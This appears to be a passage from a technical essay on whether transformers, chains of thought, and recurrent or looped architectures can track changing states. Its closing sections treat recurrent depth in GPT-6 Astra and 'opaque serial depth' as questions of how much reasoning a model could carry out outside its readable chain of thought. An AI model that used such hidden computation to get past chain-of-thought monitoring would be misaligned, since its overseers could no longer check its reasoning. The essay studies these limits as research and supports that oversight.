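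The state can unsurprisingly be decoded from these models' last layers, because they were trained to output it after every step. Training on ordinary text, by contrast, rewards a model for representing the whole arrangement only if the text depends on it. A probe for the current arrangement in the middle layers will fail on a long list even if the model goes on to answer correctly, because the vectors there represent the effects of blocks of steps. Such a failure therefore doesn't show that the model isn't tracking the state.

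Mozer and colleagues object that a state computed in a late layer is unavailable to earlier layers at later tokens. Merging makes the state available after fewer layers but doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a text lists 1,000 plain swaps and continues "Swap the cup that holds A with cup 3". Under the construction for ordinary transformers, the state after 1,000 swaps takes up to 45 layers to compute, so the first 45 layers at the new sentence can't look up which cup holds A. A higher layer can apply the instruction, but a second instruction of this kind then needs a still higher layer, so the model again needs at least one layer per update.

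It can avoid waiting by treating the instruction as a function that gives a new arrangement for each of the 120 possible old ones. No single permutation of the cups describes this instruction, because A always ends up in cup 3 and five different old arrangements lead to each possible new one. The theorem by Liu and colleagues covers such functions, so logarithmic depth is still enough. But storing an arbitrary function on the 120 arrangements takes about 830 bits, compared with 7 bits for a single arrangement or a permutation of the cups.

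The gap widens in richer worlds. If the text also describes ten lamps, each on or off, the number of possible states rises to 122,880. A program that carried the state from token to token would need 17 bits of memory. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, the width of the small network grows with the square of the number of states, from about 14,000 for the cups alone to about 15 billion. This is an upper bound for the general case. A much narrower network could be enough if the lamps and the cups never affect one another, because it could track them separately. The objection is strongest where the effect of each event depends on many facts about the current situation.

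Even transformers of logarithmic depth appear unable to handle a growing number of facts, just as they appear unable to handle a growing number of objects. For example, a long list of sentences such as "Lamp 9 is on if and only if lamps 3 and 7 are both off" could define the state of each new lamp in terms of earlier ones. Working out whether the last lamp is on is then equivalent to evaluating a Boolean circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers of logarithmic depth can't do this for all circuits unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt. A program that can write down each result and use it in the next step can easily go through the lamps one by one.

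Even in the world of five cups, tracking the state through many swaps leaves fewer layers for everything else the model has to do. In the construction for ordinary transformers, following 64 swaps takes 29 of 32 layers and leaves three for any reasoning that depends on the result. If that reasoning needs ten layers, only 22 remain for tracking, and the guaranteed length falls from 64 swaps to 16. The trained models in these experiments reached greater lengths than the construction guarantees, but they received each update as a single token and had no other task.

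## Reasoning written out as text

A model that writes the state down can spread its computation over several passes. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer of that pass can use a result that took all 32 layers to compute. Li and colleagues, who proved the bound for constant precision, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. If a model with L layers writes T tokens before it answers, information can go through up to (T + 1)L layers in sequence, or 32,032 for 32 layers and 1,000 tokens. When T grows with the length of the input, the whole process is no longer a circuit of fixed depth, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

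### Writing the arrangement after every swap

For the three swaps in the running example, the model could write three lines: B A C D E, then B C A D E, then E C A D B. To write the third line, it needs only the second line and the third swap, which exchanges cups 1 and 5.

| Cup in line 3 | Cup to copy from in line 2 | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | E |
| 2 | 2 | C |
| 3 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | D |
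| 5 | 1 | B |

The model writes each letter in one pass, in which it finds the next swap, works out which cup to copy from and copies the letter. A list of a million swaps requires five million letters, but a few layers are enough to produce each one, however many swaps came before.

Writing out each state also makes the current state available before the model processes the next instruction. If that instruction is "Swap the cup that holds A with cup 3", the model can look for A in the last line it wrote instead of storing a function with an output for each of the 120 possible arrangements. Adding ten lamps would add ten symbols to every line, whereas the general single-pass construction would need a far wider network.

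### How many tokens are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine on an input of n tokens by writing n + 1 tokens, one for the machine's state after each update and one for the answer. The same weights work for every n.

The difficult part is finding the right update. At the k-th token of the chain, the model needs the k-th update, but the number k can grow without limit. The model can, however, compute 1/k by spreading its attention evenly over the marker at the start of the text and the k − 1 chain tokens written so far, and measuring the marker's share. The position of the j-th update gets 1/j in the same way. The model turns each of these fractions, x, into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and rescales it to length one. The product of the two vectors is then

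(1 + jk) / √((1 + j²)(1 + k²)),

which is 1 if j = k and smaller otherwise. For k = 3, the score is 0.990 for the second update, 1 for the third and 0.997 for the fourth, so attention that goes entirely to the highest score retrieves the third.

For k = 1,000, the neighbouring scores are about 0.0000000000005 below 1. The construction therefore needs numbers whose precision grows with log n, and a real model would have to find the update another way. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a slightly modified normalisation step, and they caution that the theorem doesn't show that training can find such weights.

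Li and colleagues similarly proved that a transformer of fixed depth and constant precision can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for the output of each gate. Its vectors need only about log n entries. A circuit with a number of gates proportional to n can solve the S5 word problem, so a transformer can solve it in a number of tokens also proportional to n.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems that fixed-depth transformers can solve | Five cups at every length? |
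|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About log n | At most TC0 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About n | Include those of every finite-state machine | Yes |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time | Yes |

A logarithmic chain doesn't help because a circuit can try all possible chains at once. If each token is one of 120 symbols, there are 120^(log₂ n), or about n^6.9, chains of log₂ n tokens. The circuit checks whether each token in a candidate chain is the one the model would write after the preceding tokens. Because every candidate is already complete, all these checks can run in parallel, and only the model's actual chain passes. Chains of n tokens have 120^n candidates, too many for a circuit of polynomial size. Li and colleagues prove the limit on logarithmic chains for fixed-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal show only that logarithmic chains stay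 within logarithmic memory, a bound that would not rule out solving the five-cup problem.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if the chain of thought can be any length.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a chain helps by adding depth or just by giving the model more feedback in training. They trained some transformers to write the running products of a list of permutations from S5. Others learned to predict the same products at each input position but couldn't use them as input. Only the models with a chain solved the task well. Accuracy in most other settings was about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. To save computation, the researchers gave the models the correct chain and measured how often they predicted all of its tokens, so the models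 didn't have to generate a chain themselves in this test.

### Filler adds width but no depth

A model that writes a thousand dots before it answers makes a thousand passes, but because every dot is known in advance, the hardware could process them all in one pass over a longer text. The vector at the last dot is still only L layers away from the input. The dots let the model do more work in parallel, but they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

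*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows that, with a polynomial number of filler tokens, transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 and nothing else. In the proof, each filler token represents a gate or a wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers carry out one level of gates. The first layer copies values along the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. Filler can therefore make a model more capable without helping it track five cups at every length.

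Some large models do benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31% to 61%. However, the computation looked more like one ordinary pass spread over many positions than like written reasoning.

### Erasing the chain

The theorems about chains show that suitable weights exist. He and colleagues prove three results that hold for every fixed-depth transformer, however it is trained.

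The Necessity theorem covers what happens when someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or the question repeated. Accuracy then falls to or below the best that a shallow circuit can achieve, because the passes that produced the chain no longer affect the answer. The answer comes from one pass over text that a shallow circuit could have produced.

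The Depth theorem concerns imitation. Let η be the average distance between the model's distribution of chains and that of a shallow circuit, where 0 means that the two are identical and 1 that they have no chain in common. The theorem states that

accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

Replacing the model's chains with the imitations changes its accuracy by at most η, and the resulting accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, by the Necessity theorem. If a model is right on 90% of long random lists from A5, any shallow imitation must have an η of at least about 0.88. A fixed number of passes through the model is itself a shallow circuit, so no training method can compress the reasoning for such lists into a fixed number of tokens.

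According to the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit given the input and the finished chain can find the answer at least as often as the model does. The model needs only one more pass after the chain ends, so the chain must already contain the results of any long sequential calculation. With the cups, that last pass copies a letter from the final line. None of the theorems requires the chain to be readable by people, so it could be in a private code.

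In experiments, four-layer transformers that wrote the running product after every permutation from A5 had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced this chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, around the guessing rate of 1/60, or 0.0167. Models that were then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, were right 71% to 80% of the time at length 32 with their chains and at most 1.9% of the time without them.

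These numbers are consistent with the Necessity theorem but aren't strong evidence for it. The models also fell to the guessing rate on the dial with 60 positions, where a shallow circuit can be right every time. Training a model to copy its answer from a chain doesn't push it to learn another method, so it fails without the chain whether or not another method exists. The theorem, rather than these numbers, establishes that no training could have prevented the drop on long lists from A5.

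Models trained to write only every k-th product, which meant combining k permutations in each pass, also failed. Accuracy rose above guessing only when the chain contained every product. The theorems don't explain this failure, because a pass of fixed depth can combine any fixed number of permutations. Four-layer models without a chain had also tracked about 30 permutations when they received the correct product at every position in training. The sparser chains probably gave too little feedback for the models to learn the longer steps.

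When He and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write a chain in words for the A5 problem, its accuracy rose from at most 3% to 62% for four rotations and 29% for eight. Filler in place of the chain didn't help. Beyond eight rotations, no model they tested exceeded 7.5%, even with a full chain. If the errors at each rotation were independent and never cancelled, 62% for four would mean 89% accuracy per rotation, and 29% for eight would mean 86%. The chain gives the model enough depth, but each update is too unreliable for long lists. Qwen3-32B is also a small model from 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

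Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems. Erasing the chain of thought lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems by 82 percentage points. With only the first half of the chain, the model got 33% of the problems right, but that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. Shuffling the chain's sentences made almost no difference on any of the benchmarks, as we would expect if the final pass only has to find the sentence with the answer.

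### The state inside a model that uses a chain

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined how small GPT-2-style transformers carry out each state update. The models received a list of permutations from A5 and wrote the state after each one. Activation patching showed that attention moves the next permutation to the position of the last written state, where the feedforward networks in the late layers combine it with that state.

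There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of a permutation and a previous state, and 60 of these pairs lead to each new state. The researchers could assign 90% of the neurons in the last layer's small network to a single new state, because each neuron was active mainly for the pairs leading to that state. Two pairs activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons if they didn't. The models had therefore learned the machine's table of updates.

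Zhang and colleagues put errors into the chain to find out where the models got the previous state. A false state anywhere but at the end had almost no effect, but when the last written state was false, accuracy on the next one fell to 0.017. The models were therefore taking the previous state from the text. We would expect this drop from a model that applies the right permutation to the written state, because applying the same permutation to two different states never gives the same result.

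Training on chains with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896. The correct previous state could still be computed from the state before it and the latest permutation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrained model retrieves it from the vectors at the previous position. Both the text and the activations can thus carry the state, at least for one step.

The models could also learn to skip steps. When the training chains left out states at random, linear probes could decode the next state and the two after it, and the more distant states appeared in later layers. The failure with chains that include only every k-th product is therefore not a general limit on what transformers can learn. Random gaps include many short ones, which may make the longer ones easier to learn.

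Length was a more serious problem. Models trained on lists of up to 20 permutations wrote the whole chain correctly 99% of the time at length 20, 53% at 23, 9% at 25 and never at 30. Each extra permutation came with an extra forward pass, so the models had enough depth for all of these lengths, but what they had learned didn't carry over to longer lists.

### Models that write execution traces

Code world models are language models trained to simulate programs. They learn from execution traces that list each command followed by the values of all the program's variables. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested such a model on Python programs that repeatedly permute the values of five variables. The model had to write each command and the resulting values in turn.

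The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 permutations. In most failures, it wrote the wrong next command and then updated the variables correctly for that command. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at every step, so that the model only had to write the values, the final state was right 90% of the time after 128 permutations. If errors were independent and never cancelled, that would mean about 99.92% accuracy per update.

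Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also splits each step into finding the next update and applying it. Rahmani's model applied updates very well but lost its place in the program. That mistake is easier to correct than a faulty update. An ordinary program could supply the commands, for example, but the model would then no longer be simulating the whole execution by itself.

Traces are also long because they repeat the state after every command. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 4.1% of traces exceeded the limit of 8,000 tokens before they finished, nearly as many as the 4.5% that ended in a wrong answer. Some single updates also remained difficult. The model was always right on chains of five operations when the data was numbers, lists or other non-text types, but only 25% of the time when the operations were on text. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, since the same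 characters can become different tokens depending on what surrounds them.

### What written reasoning rescues

A model and the text it writes can together track the state through lists as long as the model's context window and reliability allow. The strongest of the three claims about world models, that the state changes step by step, is true of this combined system but not of the single-pass models that merged blocks of permutations.

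The claim about decodability becomes less informative when the reasoning is written out. If the last line of a chain is "E C A D B", a probe can decode the arrangement from the model's activations because the model has just taken it as input. The model needs to contain only the rule s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), because the text stores s_{t−1}. Similarly, someone who plays chess by post with a board on the table needs to know how the pieces move but doesn't have to remember where they are.

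The original argument, however, was about what a model must learn to predict text, and standard pretraining doesn't let the model write any text of its own. If a training text lists 1,000 swaps and then gives the final arrangement, the model must predict that arrangement without first writing out the intermediate steps. Being able to solve the problem by writing them out therefore doesn't lower its loss, and the minimum of about 5.9 bits on long lists still applies.

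When a text gives the arrangement after every swap, each arrangement follows from the previous one and a single swap, so a shallow model can learn to predict it almost perfectly. Low loss on such a text shows only that the model can carry out single updates. It isn't evidence that the model can follow a long history, because predicting the next arrangement requires nothing from before the previous one.

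Texts that reveal the state only occasionally fall between these two cases. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* turns lists of permutations into records of interactive Python sessions, in which print commands reveal some of the variables between updates. Transformers trained to predict the next token still failed on these records. Architectures built to carry a state forward did well, though *Understanding State-Tracking in Linear RNNs for Code Execution* reports that they learn much better from sessions with explicit intermediate states.

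Training after pretraining can teach a model to write the steps itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the input lists the links of two separate chains of points in any order and names a starting point. The model must find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. If the usual conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in one pass, because a transformer that could would also be able to solve the S5 word problem.

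A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to write out the points of a chain one after another, even if it is rewarded only for the correct endpoint. The training data must include enough easy examples that start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. The proof also assumes that the model starts with some minimal ability to take the right steps.

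Pretraining could supply that ability, since worked solutions and program logs spell out their steps. But in this setting, the model learns to use its single updates in a long chain from the reward for correct answers. The success of reasoning models is therefore evidence that a system rewarded for correct answers can learn to track a changing situation, but it doesn't show that predicting text is enough to learn this.

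### Inferences that people make automatically

One objection is that people understand changing situations without writing anything down. Someone who reads that Anna put her keys in her bag and left the bag on a train knows at once that the keys are on the train. If a language model has to write out the steps to reach the same conclusion, it doesn't seem to follow the story as a reader does.

The bound gives no reason to think a model needs a chain here. The story has two updates, and even the two-layer models of He and colleagues tracked about eight permutations in one pass. A chain becomes necessary only when many updates combine and each one matters. Most people would probably need help in those cases too, since few could follow a written list of fifty swaps of five cups without stopping after each one to note or rehearse the arrangement.

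This reply shows only that a single pass is deep enough for short inferences. It doesn't show that pretraining teaches a model to make them in one pass, and the Qwen3 models' failures without a chain of thought are a reason to doubt that it does.

The objection is harder to answer for long stories in which every step is easy. A reader who has worked out that the keys are on the train starts the next sentence knowing that, and can still be keeping track of them a thousand sentences later. A transformer that reads without writing out its reasoning can't carry its conclusions forward in this way, so it may be unable to make an easy inference that depends on a long series of earlier ones.

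## Recurrent architectures

A recurrent network can carry results forward without outputting them as text. It computes a hidden state at each token and starts from that state when it processes the next one. The fact that Anna's keys are on the train could stay in the hidden state for a thousand sentences. This is recurrence over tokens, but researchers also call a model recurrent if it applies the same layers several times before it predicts the next token, which is recurrence over depth. Only recurrence over tokens can add a sequential step with each new token, so the two have very different implications for the bound.

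### The hidden states of S4 and Mamba

A classical recurrent neural network, or RNN, updates its hidden state h by the rule

h_t = φ(Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t).

Here x_t is the vector for the current token, A and B are matrices of weights, and φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network applies φ once per token, in sequence, so its depth grows with the length of the text and the bound on transformers doesn't apply to it. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a single-layer RNN learned to compose permutations.

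The same property makes RNNs slow to train. A transformer can process all 1,000 tokens of a training text at once, but an RNN has to process them one at a time. Mozer and colleagues recall that limitations of gradient-based training also dampened interest in RNNs in the 1990s.

Researchers designed state-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, to have a hidden state and still train quickly. Within a layer, these models leave out φ:

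h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i.

If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens

h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3.

No earlier state appears on the right-hand side, so the hardware can compute all the terms at the same time and add them up.

This also lets a shallow circuit reproduce the layer. In S4, A is the same at every token, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number without mixing entries. The products therefore reduce to products of ordinary numbers. At logarithmic precision, constant-depth threshold circuits can raise a matrix of fixed size to the nth power, multiply n numbers and add n numbers. Merrill and colleagues conclude that a model with a fixed number of such layers computes only functions in TC0. If the usual conjecture is true, S4 and Mamba, like transformers,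 can't track five cups through sequences of every length. An earlier claim that linear state-space models can simulate every RNN relied on an unlimited number of layers.

The limit comes from the restrictions on A, not from the missing φ. Every rearrangement of five cups corresponds to a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, so a layer that can use any matrix A_i for each token can solve the S5 word problem by multiplying these matrices. Merrill and colleagues built such a layer, and one was enough to learn to compose permutations. It can still train in parallel, because the hardware can multiply the matrices in pairs, just as a circuit merges swaps. In 2024, they left open whether such layers would be practical in large language models.

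### Swapping two cups with one update

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer now found in several large models, uses much simpler matrices. Its hidden state is itself a matrix, S. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a version with the update

S_t = S_{t−1} α_t(I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k_t is a vector of length one, v_t is a vector of new content, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1. The layer computes all of these from its input at the current token. To read from the state, it multiplies S by another vector, q_t.

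To track the cups, the state can have one column per cup, each holding a vector that stands for a letter. At the start, k_t picks out one column at a time, and the term v_t k_tᵀ writes a letter into it. A swap adds no new content, so v_t is zero. If α_t and β_t are both 1, the update just multiplies the state by I − 2kkᵀ. For two cups, let k = (1, −1)/√2. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix,

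kkᵀ = (½, −½; −½, ½), so I − 2kkᵀ = (0, 1; 1, 0).

Multiplying (a, b) by this matrix gives (b, a), because the multiplication keeps the sum of the two columns unchanged and reverses the sign of their difference.

To swap two of the five cups, k has 1/√2 in the position of one, −1/√2 in the position of the other, and zeros elsewhere. Each of the three swaps in the running example takes one update, and the columns go from A B C D E to B A C D E, then B C A D E, then E C A D B. Every permutation of five objects is a product of at most four swaps, so these updates generate all of S5. To answer "Cup 1 now holds", q_t selects the first column.

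The factor of 2 makes the swap possible because the matrix I − 2βkkᵀ multiplies vectors along the direction k by 1 − 2β, which can be negative. The original Gated DeltaNet has β in place of 2β, so its multiplier, 1 − β, is never below zero. With β = 1, the original update replaces both a and b with their average, so the state no longer shows which letter is in which cup. A series of such updates can't produce a swap either, because a swap preserves the length of every vector, while each update shortens some vectors unless it does nothing.

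Mathematicians call these multipliers eigenvalues. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all use the form without negative eigenvalues. Their recurrent layers therefore can't make the exact swap described here, even with two cups.

An instruction such as "Swap the cup that holds A with cup 3" is harder. The right k depends on where A is, but the layer computes k from its input, not its own state. If k depended on the state, the layer could no longer train in parallel. The model can still carry out such instructions one layer at a time, as a transformer can. Mozer and colleagues point out more generally that tracking a state indefinitely under an arbitrary update rule requires steps that can't run in parallel across the text during training. Gated DeltaNet doesn't need such steps for plain swaps because swaps are easy to merge.

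### Olmo Hybrid

Recurrent layers have a limited memory. In Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, the state of each Gated DeltaNet layer contains about 550,000 numbers, however long the text is. A standard attention layer stores information about every token, which would take 268 million numbers for a text of about 32,000 tokens. Recurrent networks therefore have trouble copying long passages and recalling details from them, both of which attention does well.

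Olmo Hybrid combines recurrent and attention layers. It follows the design of an earlier transformer, Olmo 3, but in each group of four layers, the first three are Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues and the fourth is an attention layer.

Merrill and colleagues prove that such hybrids can solve problems, related to evaluating code, that neither type of layer can solve alone. In state-based recall, a model must track a changing state and then use the result to look something up. For example, a program might store a long list of random entries, set five variables to different positions in the list, swap the variables many times, and then print the entry at the position given by the first variable.

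If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer can't always compute the right position. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers can track the swaps, but it can't store the list once it is long enough. In a hybrid, a recurrent layer can track the variables, and the next attention layer can fetch the entry. But if each fetched entry determined the next swap, the model would need another pair of layers for every such step.

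Hybrids also learned problems of this kind on artificial tasks. Olmo Hybrid learned more efficiently from ordinary text than Olmo 3 did, but that doesn't show that better state tracking was the reason.

### Errors in the hidden state

In the formula for Olmo Hybrid, α and β are always less than 1, so a swap is never exact. Suppose α is close enough to 1 to ignore, but β is 0.995. Each swap then multiplies the difference between the two columns by −0.99 instead of −1. After 100 swaps of the same two cups, each column is a mixture of 68% of the right letter and 32% of the wrong one. After 500 swaps, the mixture is 50.3% to 49.7%.

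Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that layers without a nonlinear update can't both preserve their states exactly and correct errors. Suppose such a layer represents each state g by a vector c_g, and consider a series of inputs that leaves every state as it was, such as swapping the same two cups twice. As a whole, the series turns a hidden state h into Ah + b, for some matrix A and vector b. If the layer tracks perfectly, Ac_g + b = c_g for every state. Subtracting the same equation for another state, g′, gives

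A(c_g − c_{g′}) = c_g − c_{g′}.

So A leaves the difference between any two states unchanged. An error that moves the hidden state part of the way from one state towards another is a multiple of the difference between them, so A leaves the error unchanged too.

A nonlinear update can remove the error. Let 1 and −1 represent the two arrangements of two cups. The linear swap h → −h turns a faulty value of 0.7 into −0.7 and then back into 0.7. The nonlinear swap h → −tanh(3h) turns 0.7 into −0.970, then 0.994, then −0.995, and then alternates between about 0.995 and −0.995. Writing the state as text has a similar effect, because the model must output one letter and the next pass receives exactly that letter.

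Without correction, small errors can add up. If each round of updates pushes the hidden state by η toward the nearest wrong state, a distance M away, the hidden state gets halfway there after about M/(2η) rounds. With states at 1 and −1 and a push of 0.001, that takes 1,000 rounds.

Chung and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on lists of up to 60 inputs and tested them on lists of up to 1,000. The table gives the longest list on which the best version was at least 90% accurate, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the network did not learn the task.

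| Network | Two cups | Dial with six positions | Three cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (several updates per token) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Linear, with a full matrix gated by the token | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Classical RNN with tanh | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

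Only the classical RNN and one other network, whose update also depends nonlinearly on the state, passed every test. For the linear networks, Chung and colleagues divided the spread of the hidden states that represent the same arrangement by the distance between those that represent different arrangements. With three cups, the point at which this ratio passed one half predicted the length at which accuracy broke down.

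They also added random noise to the hidden state after 20 inputs. The nonlinear networks removed the noise while keeping information about the arrangement. In the linear networks shown, the noise either grew, or faded because the whole state was shrinking.

These results qualify the theorems about what the layers can express. All three tasks are solvable in TC0, yet Gated DeltaNet lost track of three cups between 200 and 300 inputs. But one two-layer linear network was still accurate after 1,000 inputs, so a linear layer can be reliable over a useful number of inputs. The tests did not include five cups or hybrids with attention. In a hybrid, a higher layer could correct the state it reads, but it could not return the corrected state to the recurrent layer below.

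### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs its extra steps within each token instead of from one token to the next. Running a block of L layers R times gives a transformer with RL layers, some of which share weights. The circuit that reproduces it has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)RL, which still doesn't depend on the length of the text. A model that runs 32 layers four times is therefore under the same bound as an ordinary transformer with 128 layers.

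The fixed-depth bound no longer applies if the number of loops grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log n loops are enough to track five shuffled cups through a text of length n, with the same weights at every length.

Mozer and colleagues object that looping "does not enable indefinite state tracking", since an arbitrary update can use up a layer and a fixed number of loops provides a fixed number of layers. For plain swaps, this is compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's result, because the number of loops in their result grows with the length of the list.

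Most published recurrent models loop only a few times. Nanbeige 4.2 runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44, according to an article on looped transformers by the researcher Sebastian Raschka. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes a literature survey that an AI model wrote at the essayist's request. The survey lists four loops for Ouro and two for the larger Loopie. The essay also describes an exception, Huginn, which was trained with up to 32 loops and then run with 64.

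The depth of a looped model can depend on how information moves between tokens as well as on the number of loops. In the usual design, information from earlier tokens can only move from earlier loops to later ones. But a model can save memory by letting an early loop at a new token read what a late loop computed at the previous token. Information can then return to an early loop at each new token, so the depth can grow with the length of the text even though the number of loops per token is fixed.

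### Feeding the top layer back

When an ordinary transformer generates text, only the chosen token returns to the bottom of the stack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most 16.6 bits of information per step. In August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, introduced a design that also returns the vector from the top layer, which they call latent feedback. The input for the next step is

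W^H h_{t−1} ⊙ σ(W^G e_t).

Here h_{t−1} is the top-layer vector from the previous step, e_t is the vector for the chosen token, W^H and W^G are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, so the token controls how much of each entry gets through. These operations add less than 1% to the computation for each generated token.

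Wang and colleagues point out that generating T tokens with L layers allows on the order of TL sequential steps, with or without latent feedback. But with the feedback, intermediate results no longer have to fit into the text. Unlike an ordinary transformer, the model could write a row of dots while passing the arrangement of the cups from step to step in its vectors.

Wang and colleagues train with up to three passes over the whole text, processing all positions in parallel, because training on exact feedback would require processing one token at a time, as in a classical RNN. Each pass after the first combines the text with the top-layer vectors from the previous pass, shifted by one position. In one run with a billion-parameter model, 75% of the training batches had one pass, 22% had two and 3% had three. The three-pass batches kept the model stable for as many as 1,000 passes; without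 them, it became unstable when feedback continued for longer than in training. The models performed about as well as ordinary transformers trained on 1.5 times as much text.

Because of this shortcut, the bound still limits what these models can learn from predicting text. Every prediction scored in training comes from at most three passes, so its depth is at most about three times that of an ordinary transformer, however long the text is. The minimum loss of about 5.9 bits on long random lists of permutations therefore still applies, including when the model answers immediately after reading a prompt, because it reads the prompt in a small, fixed number of passes.

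Wang and colleagues also found that passes beyond the third hardly changed the vectors or the loss on new text. This suggests that, on such text, a transformer three times as deep could have computed nearly all of what the feedback carried. It doesn't show whether the models use longer chains of feedback when they generate text themselves.

Mozer and colleagues describe a compromise called blockwise recurrence, in which a model processes a block of tokens in parallel and then passes a state to the next block. With blocks of 100 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens takes ten sequential passes. The depth therefore grows with the length of the text, but training has to process the blocks in order.

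### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its GPT-6 Astra model. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the technique applies to part of the architecture. OpenAI researchers told critics that they had limited its use to keep the model's written reasoning legible. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no details of the architecture.

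OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops.

If Pachocki meant the depth of a single forward pass, the bound applies to Astra just as it does to GPT-4, because doubling a fixed depth still gives a fixed depth. Neither model would then be able to track five cups through shuffles of every length without written reasoning.

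At the input lengths people use, however, doubling the depth can make a large difference. In the construction for ordinary transformers, 45 layers can track 1,024 swaps, and 85 layers can track 1,048,576, which is 1,024 squared. Trained models may gain less from extra depth, especially when it comes from loops that reuse the same weights.

Pachocki gives a ratio rather than a number of layers, and doesn't specify whether this means the depth of one pass or of a whole generated text. It therefore remains unclear whether information can move back down between tokens. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the essay quotes, asks whether OpenAI could easily run Astra with many more loops than it does now. This matters for the bound too, because the number of loops isn't constant if operators raise it for longer texts.

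### Opaque serial depth

Developers read models' chains of thought to check what the models are doing, so they want to know how much a model can compute between one readable token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of this, called opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the whole process of generating text as one circuit and mark the points where its content is readable, such as the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between marked points. They measure each stretch by the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function, so unnecessary steps don't count.

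The gates in these circuits have at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels. The measure therefore rises slowly with text length, even for a transformer. In the TC0 theorem, depth stays constant because a threshold gate can take any number of inputs.

For a model with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a depth of O(L(log T + log D)) for transformers and O((L + T) log D) for recurrent networks. The formula for recurrent networks is an upper bound, and it is far too high for linear layers such as Gated DeltaNet, because their updates can be combined in pairs, which lets a much shallower circuit compute the same result. The table applies the definition to several designs with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens. It leaves out constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

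| Design | Formula | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L(log T + log D) | 928 |
| Transformer with four loops | 4L(log T + log D) | 3,712 |
| Linear recurrent layers | L log T log D | 6,528 |
| Classical RNN | (L + T) log D | 1.6 million |
| Latent feedback on every token | TL(log T + log D) | 122 million |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out upper bounds, with constant factors included, for Google's Gemma 3 models.

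| Model | Depth for T tokens | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
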